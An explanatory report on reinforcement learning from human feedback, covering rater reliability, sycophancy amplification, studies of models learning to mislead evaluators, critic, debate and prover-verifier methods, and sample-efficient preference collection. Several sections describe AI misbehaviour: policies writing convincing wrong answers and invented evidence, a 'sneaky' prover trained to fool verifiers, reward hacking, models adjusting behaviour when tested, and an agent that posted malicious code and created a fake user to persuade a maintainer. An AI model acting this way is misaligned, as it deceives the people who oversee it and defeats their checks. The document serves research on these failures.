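Raters without an opinion may not choose at random. If they tend to pick the first answer or the longer one, a reward model can learn that habit as though it were a preference. Randomising the order of the answers keeps the model from learning a preference for the first answer, but not for the longer one. Inconsistent judgements are therefore worth learning from if their variation is random or reflects considerations that also matter to users. To establish this, the developer needs to know both how often raters change their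 minds and why.

### Getting more reliable judgements

Repeating items is a cheap way to find raters who guess. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that 5% to 8% of each rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and they consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate consistency. At $0.50 a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. With 20 repeats, the standard error for a rater who is 80% consistent is about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary raters. Repeats also don't catch raters who consistently misunderstand the task, such as one who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

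A "cannot tell" option lets people without an opinion avoid guessing. It should be separate from "equally good", as it was for Christiano and colleagues, because a tie is evidence that two outputs have similar value. Lian and colleagues point out that it is hard to set a common standard for how close two outputs must be to count as tied. In their training data, they treated two videos that passed as tied but not two that failed, since one failure can be much worse than another.

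Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", let raters mark close calls without discarding them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, extended the Bradley–Terry formula to use such grades. Their model divides the range of possible reward gaps with thresholds. If the thresholds for a five-grade scale are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and A's reward exceeds B's by s, then

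P(A slightly better) = 1/(1 + exp(s − 2)) − 1/(1 + exp(s − 0.5))

When s is 1, the probability is 35% for "A slightly better", 27% for "A much better", 20% for "about the same" and 18% for the two grades that favour B combined. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, so developers don't have to decide in advance how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better".

In one test, a reward model trained this way made 282 errors on a standard benchmark, compared with 433 for a model trained with the ordinary formula. It beat simpler ways of using grades less consistently, and lost to one of them in some settings. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested artificial errors, and found that average accuracy barely changed when they moved every label by one grade or replaced 25% of the labels at random. Learned thresholds can therefore compensate for evaluators who uniformly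 grade too generously, but not for evaluators who prefer the wrong answer.

Expert raters help most when the right answer depends on knowledge. A housing lawyer can spot a false claim about a lease that most readers would miss. Expertise is less useful for questions without a clear standard. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* suggests this, since its experts showed low consistency on some faults.

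Giving less weight to inconsistent raters is riskier. It would have made the pooled harm ratings in PluriHarms stricter, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether weighting or filtering improves reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so developers can't screen raters by background instead of repeating items.

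If raters disagree because of their values, developers can model the disagreement instead of averaging the ratings. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Raters' traits and the interactions between them explained about 7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. Adapting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their judgements. This approach requires enough judgements from each person, and it will fit noise if those judgements are unstable. It also doesn't settle whose preferences should count when a model has to give everyone the same answer.

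## When training exploits the evaluator's mistakes

Training can amplify a bias that raters share, because the policy learns to write more of whatever triggers that bias. New human judgements correct errors that only the reward model makes, but they repeat the errors it learned from raters.

### Reward-model errors and human errors

When a reward model overrates 100-word summaries, people can correct it by judging some of them, which is the usual remedy for overoptimisation.

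If evaluators don't check a summary against the original post, they may approve one that says three months' rent when the post says two. They will repeat the mistake in new judgements, and a reward model fitted to those judgements will become better at imitating people who don't check numbers.

To tell these cases apart, developers can compare the reward model's score with ordinary evaluators' approval, and both with a careful check by people who have enough time and knowledge:

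| What happens in training | Reward-model score | Ordinary approval | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs really improve | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| The policy exploits the reward model's errors | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls |
| The policy exploits people's errors | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls |

Without the careful check, exploiting people's errors looks the same as real improvement.

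### Why approval can rise without quality

The argument that this will happen runs as follows:

1. Evaluators make predictable mistakes, such as approving fluent answers without checking them.
2. Training rewards the policy for approval, whatever the reason for it.
3. The policy can find outputs that trigger the mistakes.
4. Approval can therefore rise while quality stays the same or falls.

A simple formula shows what the third step depends on. Let q be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

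approval = q × t + (1 − q) × f

Suppose a policy answers 50% of questions correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. The policy can raise that rate to 64% by answering 60% of questions correctly, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve 48% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on which is easier to learn.

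The more accurate evaluators are, the more a policy gains by being correct. If they approve 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, getting 60% of answers right instead of 50% raises approval by 8 percentage points. To gain as much through persuasion, the policy would have to get evaluators to approve 26% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. If evaluators can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, they approve both at the same rate, and getting more answers right doesn't raise approval.

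### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Much of the research on evaluators' predictable mistakes concerns their preference for responses that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) found that five AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. To look for a cause, they labelled features of the responses in existing preference data and estimated how each affected people's choices. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

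Later work narrows this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF and one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. It took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that the pressure to agree depends on the claim, the subject, how open the user is to correction, and how the developers collected the judgements, so preference data doesn't uniformly teach flattery.

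The first premise therefore holds for some questions and some evaluators. A dataset's average can hide this because raters may favour deserved agreement on most topics but undeserved agreement on a few.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to work out how much training increases agreement. They proved that, for a given prompt, the share of answers that endorse a user's false belief changes by

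p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where p is that share before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over the answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers.

Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time with the tenant who wrongly hopes to owe only half the rent, and evaluators prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 62% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. With β at 0.25, m₁ is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as large as m₀, and the policy's rate of agreement rises from 20% to 65%.

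The factor p × (1 − p) limits the effect when the starting policy already gives the right answer almost every time. If it agreed with the tenant only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to 0.7%.

Training can also increase agreement when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, have a reward of 2.5. With β at 1, agreement falls from 20% to 16%. With stronger training, at a β of 0.5, the charming answers become common enough to raise agreement to 35%. A developer who tested for sycophancy after the gentler run would see an improvement that the stronger run would reverse.

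In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived the smallest correction to the reward that prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In the tenant example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing answer would keep the rate at 20%. But the developer has to know which users' beliefs are false to avoid penalising agreement with true ones.

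### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

These results concern a bias that exists before training, but a policy might also learn new ways to mislead people during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would make a model misleading without instructions to deceive. They note that the human tests by Sharma and colleagues used a model that was explicitly given such instructions.

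The experiments used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test. There were 34 of these tests on average. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

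For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 evaluators through the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After each evaluator judged ten practice arguments, the researchers kept 35 and dropped those with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model said. For the programming task, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10, removing those who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or who wrote careless tests.

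Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, and could consult the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They judged both versions on 250 questions per task.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this task, and the other from general comparisons on Chatbot Arena. The programming task had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators.

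Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but evaluators' verdicts changed considerably:

| Training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

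The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the formula, f rose by 18 to 24 points while q hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss.

The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540). Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

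After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the starting model sometimes defended answer A and then switched to B. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the hidden ones. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

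When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, correctness rose and the rate of wrongly approved answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### What a re-examination found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code for the reading task. During training, the code cut the stories off after 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

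Under these conditions, the policy usually couldn't produce the right answer and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the policy's arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, which they prompted to reason before answering. They also gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories account for most of the gain. Accuracy in that run still didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original code.

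*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices. They also point out that judges in the earlier studies that inspired the design had other help checking the arguments.

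The critique also has gaps, since it reran only one of the three settings and measured accuracy and reward without human evaluators. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence, although its reward came from two tests rather than human judgements.

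Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, as with the GPT-4o update. They dispute the size of the effect when developers train on paid annotators' judgements. The two sets of results are compatible if training favours persuasion over correctness mainly when evaluators can't check an answer and the model can't easily get it right. Both conditions held in the faulty reading experiment, but they would also hold for tasks too difficult for both the evaluators and the model.

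### Critiques written by a model

One way to make training reward correctness more is to help evaluators find mistakes. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to point out flaws in summaries. People wrote example critiques, and the models learned to imitate them. An evaluator then read a passage, a summary and several of the model's critiques, and listed the flaws in the summary. For the summary that says the flatmate owes three months' rent, a useful critique would be "The post says two months".

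The method assumes that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. An evaluator who reads the critique can look up one number in the post instead of verifying every claim in the summary.

Evaluators who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than those who didn't. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading, and evaluators with critiques found the intended flaw in these 50% more often. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, where flaws were harder to find. These experiments measured how many flaws people found, not how much a policy would improve after training on the assisted judgements.

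The model in this study always produced a critique when asked, even for a perfect summary, so its critiques could lead an evaluator to mark down a good summary over an invented or trivial fault. Saunders and colleagues also trained the model to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a critique was helpful. Developers can use these estimates to filter the critiques.

The researchers compared three abilities in the same model:

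- generating a good answer
- discriminating between good and flawed answers, by estimating the probability that an answer contains a flaw
- critiquing an answer, by describing a flaw that a person can verify

The generator-discriminator gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it writes them. If the gap is large, the model produces answers that it can recognise as flawed. The discriminator-critique gap concerns flaws that the model detects but doesn't explain. For example, it might give a summary a 90% chance of being flawed but criticise only its style, leaving the evaluator no way to confirm the real problem.

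Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to critique answers was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into words. Such a critic is least helpful when it detects a flaw in the policy's answer but leaves it out of the critique.

### Critics for code

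OpenAI later applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code and describe them, which showed what a good critique should mention. The team then used RLHF to train a critic on raters' choices between critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than paid reviewers did.

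The critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead an evaluator to reject a working program. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so people are still useful for filtering out false reports.

Training a critic on human approval also repeats the original problem, since raters may reward a criticism that sounds expert even if it is wrong. Deliberately inserted bugs offer some protection because the researchers know where they are. But a critic that finds inserted bugs well may still miss bugs that a policy has learned to hide.

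### Debate

In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one model argued for one answer, and nobody had a reason to expose its invented quotations. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and respond to each other, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning. Researchers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so honest arguments will win more often.

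The evidence on debate comes mainly from reading-comprehension questions about a passage the judge can't see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), people debated, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), language models debated, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

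An earlier study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), had a negative result, so the way a debate is set up matters. Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the passage and had a program mark which quotations were genuine, so judges had some facts to rely on.

Debate adds the risk that the more skilful debater wins with the wrong answer. This risk is greatest when the dispute depends on a long chain of reasoning that the judge can't follow, and no quotation can settle it. Training a policy to win debates also trains it to persuade people, which helps it mislead them outside a debate.

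### Prover-verifier training

If a task has checkable answers, developers can train a model to write solutions that are easy to verify. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this for school mathematics problems. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a smaller one that estimates whether a solution is correct. Training alternates between them:

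1. The verifier learns from solutions whose final answers the researchers can check.
2. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A "sneaky" prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier retrains on the new solutions, including those that fooled it.

Like a GAN's discriminator, the verifier keeps adapting to the policy, but it learns from whether solutions are correct rather than whether they resemble human examples. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training.

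The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading evaluators. The helpful prover is somewhat less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. The method also needs correct answers for its training problems, and a verifier trained on school mathematics may not detect a new kind of error in a legal argument.

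### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

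*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the view of Christiano and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that RLHF gives a model an incentive to score highly rather than teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In September 2026, Christiano had written in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could motivate agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks in pursuit of goals correlated with reward.

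One of his examples involves deceiving a person who reviews a model's work. According to Field, a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task. It then created a second, fake user to help persuade the human maintainer that the change was reasonable.

Christiano's argument goes beyond what the experiments on evaluators have shown. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the trained policies wrote more convincing wrong answers, but this doesn't show that they aimed to deceive anyone. In the GitHub case, an agent did work to deceive someone, but the case doesn't show that human approval during training caused the behaviour.

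### How far better checks can go

Better checks can limit the effect, and some of the evidence for this comes from the disputed experiment. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people much less, and the full-story rerun by Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy. Developers can run hidden tests on a program or have a housing lawyer check advice about a lease. They can also use held-out evaluators, whose judgements never enter training, and give them more time than ordinary raters.

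Such an audit can be small. Suppose 20% of the answers that evaluators approved were wrong before training, and 30% are wrong afterwards. If experts check about 150 approved answers from each version of the model, the expected difference is two standard errors. The audit would reveal a problem that approval rates don't show, at a small fraction of the cost of having experts label the training data.

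Each check has a weakness. Experts are scarce, and the consequences of legal or medical advice may take months to appear. Held-out evaluators can share the ordinary raters' blind spots. Automated checks can also be exploited. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) finds that tests which are harder to exploit reduce cheating, but that no known solution is robust as models become more capable. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants.

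Christiano expects fixing exploits and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent systems under control.

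## How much a model can learn from each judgement

Careful evaluators are scarce, so developers want each judgement to improve the model as much as possible. Sample efficiency is the performance a model gains per human judgement. If method A reaches a 60% win rate with 10,000 comparisons and method B needs 40,000, A is four times as sample-efficient at that win rate.

A method that needs few judgements can still be expensive. It may need more computing, for example to generate 20 candidate answers for every pair an evaluator sees. It may also pick comparisons that take people longer. If a method halves the number of comparisons but each one takes twice as long, it saves no human time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues expected diminishing returns from reducing the number of judgements further in Atari games, because computing cost about as much as the non-expert labour.

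### Bits per judgement

Information theory measures an answer by how much uncertainty it removes. If the probability of one answer to a two-way question is p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. H is 1 when both answers are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when the answer is certain. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and less if the developer could have predicted the choice.

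A comparison carries at most 1 bit, and errors lower that limit. If a share ε of judgements flips at random, the limit falls to 1 − H(ε) bits, where H is the binary entropy. With ε at 25%, that is 0.19 bits, so it takes at least five judgements to obtain one bit. Without errors, 20,000 comparisons hold no more than 2,500 bytes, about a page of plain text, and with 25% of judgements flipped they hold less than 500. This is far too little to teach a model grammar or housing law, so comparisons work mainly by changing how often the model uses abilities it already has.

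Other kinds of judgement have higher limits:

| Judgement | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two outputs | 2 | 1 bit |
| Comparison on a five-grade scale | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Ranking of nine outputs | 362,880 | 18.5 bits |

For InstructGPT, a ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons, but the ranking holds at most 18.5 bits because many of those comparisons follow from others. A written comment can also hold more than a single comparison, which holds at most 1 bit. A comment that identifies one fault out of 32 equally likely ones carries 5 bits, and it may also explain how to fix the fault. But if the comment takes two minutes to write and a comparison takes ten seconds, the evaluator could make 12 comparisons in the same time, for up to 12 bits.

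With a discriminator, people do all their work before training. Suppose a model gives each word of a 20-word human summary a probability of one in four. The summary carries 40 bits of information. Once the discriminator has enough such examples, it can score any number of outputs without further human work. However, those bits describe how people write rather than which outputs they prefer.

### Do more judgements keep helping?

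The simplest way to give a model more information is to collect more judgements, but the returns diminish. Aouad and colleagues derived their square-root-of-log formula from a simple argument. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different outputs. If the true reward of each output is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the comparisons reveal nothing about any other output. The best a policy can do is to pick the best of those 2M, whose average lead over a typical output is at most

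σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2M))

This limit is 4.6σ for 20,000 comparisons and 5.1σ for 200,000, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 10%. The assumption of independent rewards is strong because it means that a good output gives no information about how to write a better one, whereas a real reward model generalises from the outputs people have judged.

Experiments with language models also show diminishing returns, but some increased the number of prompts rather than judgements. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts with a fixed reward model. The reward kept rising, but results on mathematics and programming benchmarks improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger policies also gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter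 policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one.

Hou and colleagues found that their reward model improved steadily when they gave it more training data, which consisted of solutions to 11,000 mathematics problems, labelled as right or wrong. For a given number of solutions, covering more problems worked better than collecting more solutions to each. This suggests that judgements should cover many different prompts, although human preferences are noisier than right-or-wrong labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* cites this work as evidence that much more preference data brings insignificant gains, but this test did not increase the number of human preferences.

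Adding prompts also doesn't help much when the reward is wrong. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added five million prompts to an original one million and saw no improvement. The reward model rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts. When the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and scored well because of the reward model's errors. They got better results by keeping only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and starting training with programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are harder to exploit.

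*WorldPM* (2025) increased the number of human preferences, using 15 million from public forums to train reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models became steadily better at detecting deceptive features of answers. Only the larger models improved on questions with objective answers, and results on tests of subjective preferences showed no trend with scale. More judgements may therefore help a reward model recognise errors but not predict taste, perhaps because tastes differ.

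### Asking where reward models disagree

A developer can use active selection, which means choosing more informative comparisons instead of collecting more judgements. If the longer summaries of the flatmate post are usually the ones that mention the unpaid rent, comparing another long summary that mentions it with a short one that doesn't won't show which feature evaluators like. The developer can find out by comparing a short summary that mentions the rent with a long one that doesn't.

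An ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data, can find such pairs automatically. The information that an answer provides about which of the models is right is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If half of the models give summary A a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, the average prediction is 50% and the formula gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If every model predicts 50%, the average is the same, but the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The evaluator's choice is equally hard to predict in both cases, but it is evidence for some models over others only in the first.

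Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way in 2017. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which three reward models' predictions varied most. In an ablation, they picked pairs at random instead, again using a program's error-free answers in place of people's.

Active selection gave mixed results, and on some tasks it made the policy worse. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing comparisons by how much the answers were expected to help. Reward models may disagree about comparisons that aren't useful, such as one between two strange ways for a robot to lie on its back. Learning which one a person prefers won't teach the robot to walk. Three models also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

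Choosing comparisons carefully has some theoretical support. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection method with a guarantee on how many labels it needs. This guarantee depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier ones mainly covered the worst case.

### Google DeepMind's four algorithms

The largest reported gain comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma on 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, programming, mathematics and summarisation. Each prompt produced one choice between two answers, and the choices arrived in batches of 64.

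A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro took the place of human evaluators. It was trained on real human feedback and chose between answers at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The same reward model then measured each policy's win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

The researchers compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | When the models change | Which pair the evaluator sees |
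|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the choices are in | Two random answers from the original policy |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches (25,600 choices), restarting from the original models | Two random answers from the latest policy |
| Online | After every batch | Two random answers out of 16 from the current policy |
| Uncertainty-guided | After every batch | The pair with the most disagreement, out of 16 answers from the current policy |

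The last algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. They share its main network, so they increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 answers, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that the evaluator will choose one answer over the other. The algorithm then picks the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The variance is 0.16 if half of the ensemble predicts 90% and half predicts 10%, and zero if all predict 50%.

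In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice between them would show which reading the evaluator preferred.

Both online algorithms needed a further change to keep working. When the policy compares its answer Y with another answer Y′, the basic signal for Y is the predicted probability that Y wins, minus 0.5. With this signal, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The researchers added a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

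signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 0.5 + ε

Suppose Y has a 70% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals are 0.2 for Y and −0.2 for Y′. With a nudge ε of 0.05, an invented value, they are 0.25 and −0.15. The nudge probably helps because a negative signal makes an answer less probable without determining what replaces it, and the replacement may be nonsense. The nudge makes every answer the policy writes slightly more probable. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

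The reward model also lets the algorithms learn more from each judgement. For every 64 choices, the policy trains on the 64 prompts the evaluator saw and on 64 others that only the reward model scores. When the researchers updated the policy from the choices without a reward model, the results were much weaker.

The uncertainty-guided algorithm matched the offline algorithm's performance at 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues put this gain at more than tenfold, compared with two to five times in earlier work on active selection. But the tenfold figure combines several changes, and active selection accounts for only part of it, since the online algorithm with random pairs also did much better than the offline one. The experiment also used one simulated evaluator for both training and testing, so a policy that exploited the evaluator's errors would appear to improve.

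### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion offline ones, a gain of 1,000 times. They did not run either experiment. They fitted the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each algorithm, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extended the two curves. The offline curve has to stay accurate up to 5,000 times as many choices as the experiment used.

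The projection depends heavily on the shape of the curves. Under this formula, the number of offline choices needed to match the new algorithm grows as a power of the number of choices the new algorithm uses. The paper reports that about 20,000 choices with the new algorithm match 200,000 offline ones, and that 1 million match 1 billion, which implies a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, 1 million choices would match about 230 million offline ones, a 230-fold gain. If it were 1, the gain would stay tenfold. The experiment supports a tenfold gain in simulation, but the 1,000-fold figure is a prediction that nobody has tested.

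### Sending only contested prompts to the evaluator

The DeepMind algorithm asks for a judgement on every prompt, even if the reward models already agree about the answers. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, introduced a method that asks only about contested prompts and labels the rest itself. In each round, it works through 128 prompts as follows:

1. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each of 20 reward models votes for its favourite.
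2. AERO measures how divided the votes are. If p_j is the share of votes for answer j, the vote entropy is −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂ + …). It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.69 for an even split between two answers.
3. AERO divides the prompts into a low-entropy group and a high-entropy group. It chooses the cut-off that maximises the share of prompts in one group, times the share in the other, times the squared difference between the groups' average entropies.
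4. For each high-entropy prompt, the evaluator compares two answers. One is the favourite of a randomly chosen reward model, and the other is the answer whose reward gap from it varies most across the ensemble.
5. For each low-entropy prompt, AERO takes the pair of answers on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident, and uses that prediction as the label.

In step 3, for example, four prompts might have entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. A cut in the middle gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.12, and a cut after the first gives 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.53² = 0.05, so AERO cuts in the middle. Because the cut-off adapts to each batch, the share of prompts in the high-entropy group ranged from 19% to 66%.

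The policy trains on both kinds of label with DPO. The reward models train only on the evaluator's answers, not on their own predictions. In the first eight rounds, every prompt goes to the evaluator because the reward models are still unreliable.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods. Online DPO asks the evaluator to compare two ordinary answers to every prompt. COPO does the same but also encourages the policy to explore unfamiliar answers. SEA uses an ensemble to choose pairs and labels some of them itself, but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts the evaluator sees. The table gives each method's final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of evaluator judgements in brackets.

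| Model | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12.9% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 40.5% (38,400) | 38.9% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did about as well as SEA, or better, with 30% to 40% fewer judgements. The differences between AERO, SEA and COPO on the smallest model are within the margin of error, and the results for the largest model come from a single run. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, none of the methods showed a clear benefit for the largest model, whose win rate after correcting for style was 17.2% with AERO, 17.7% with online DPO and 17.0% before this training.

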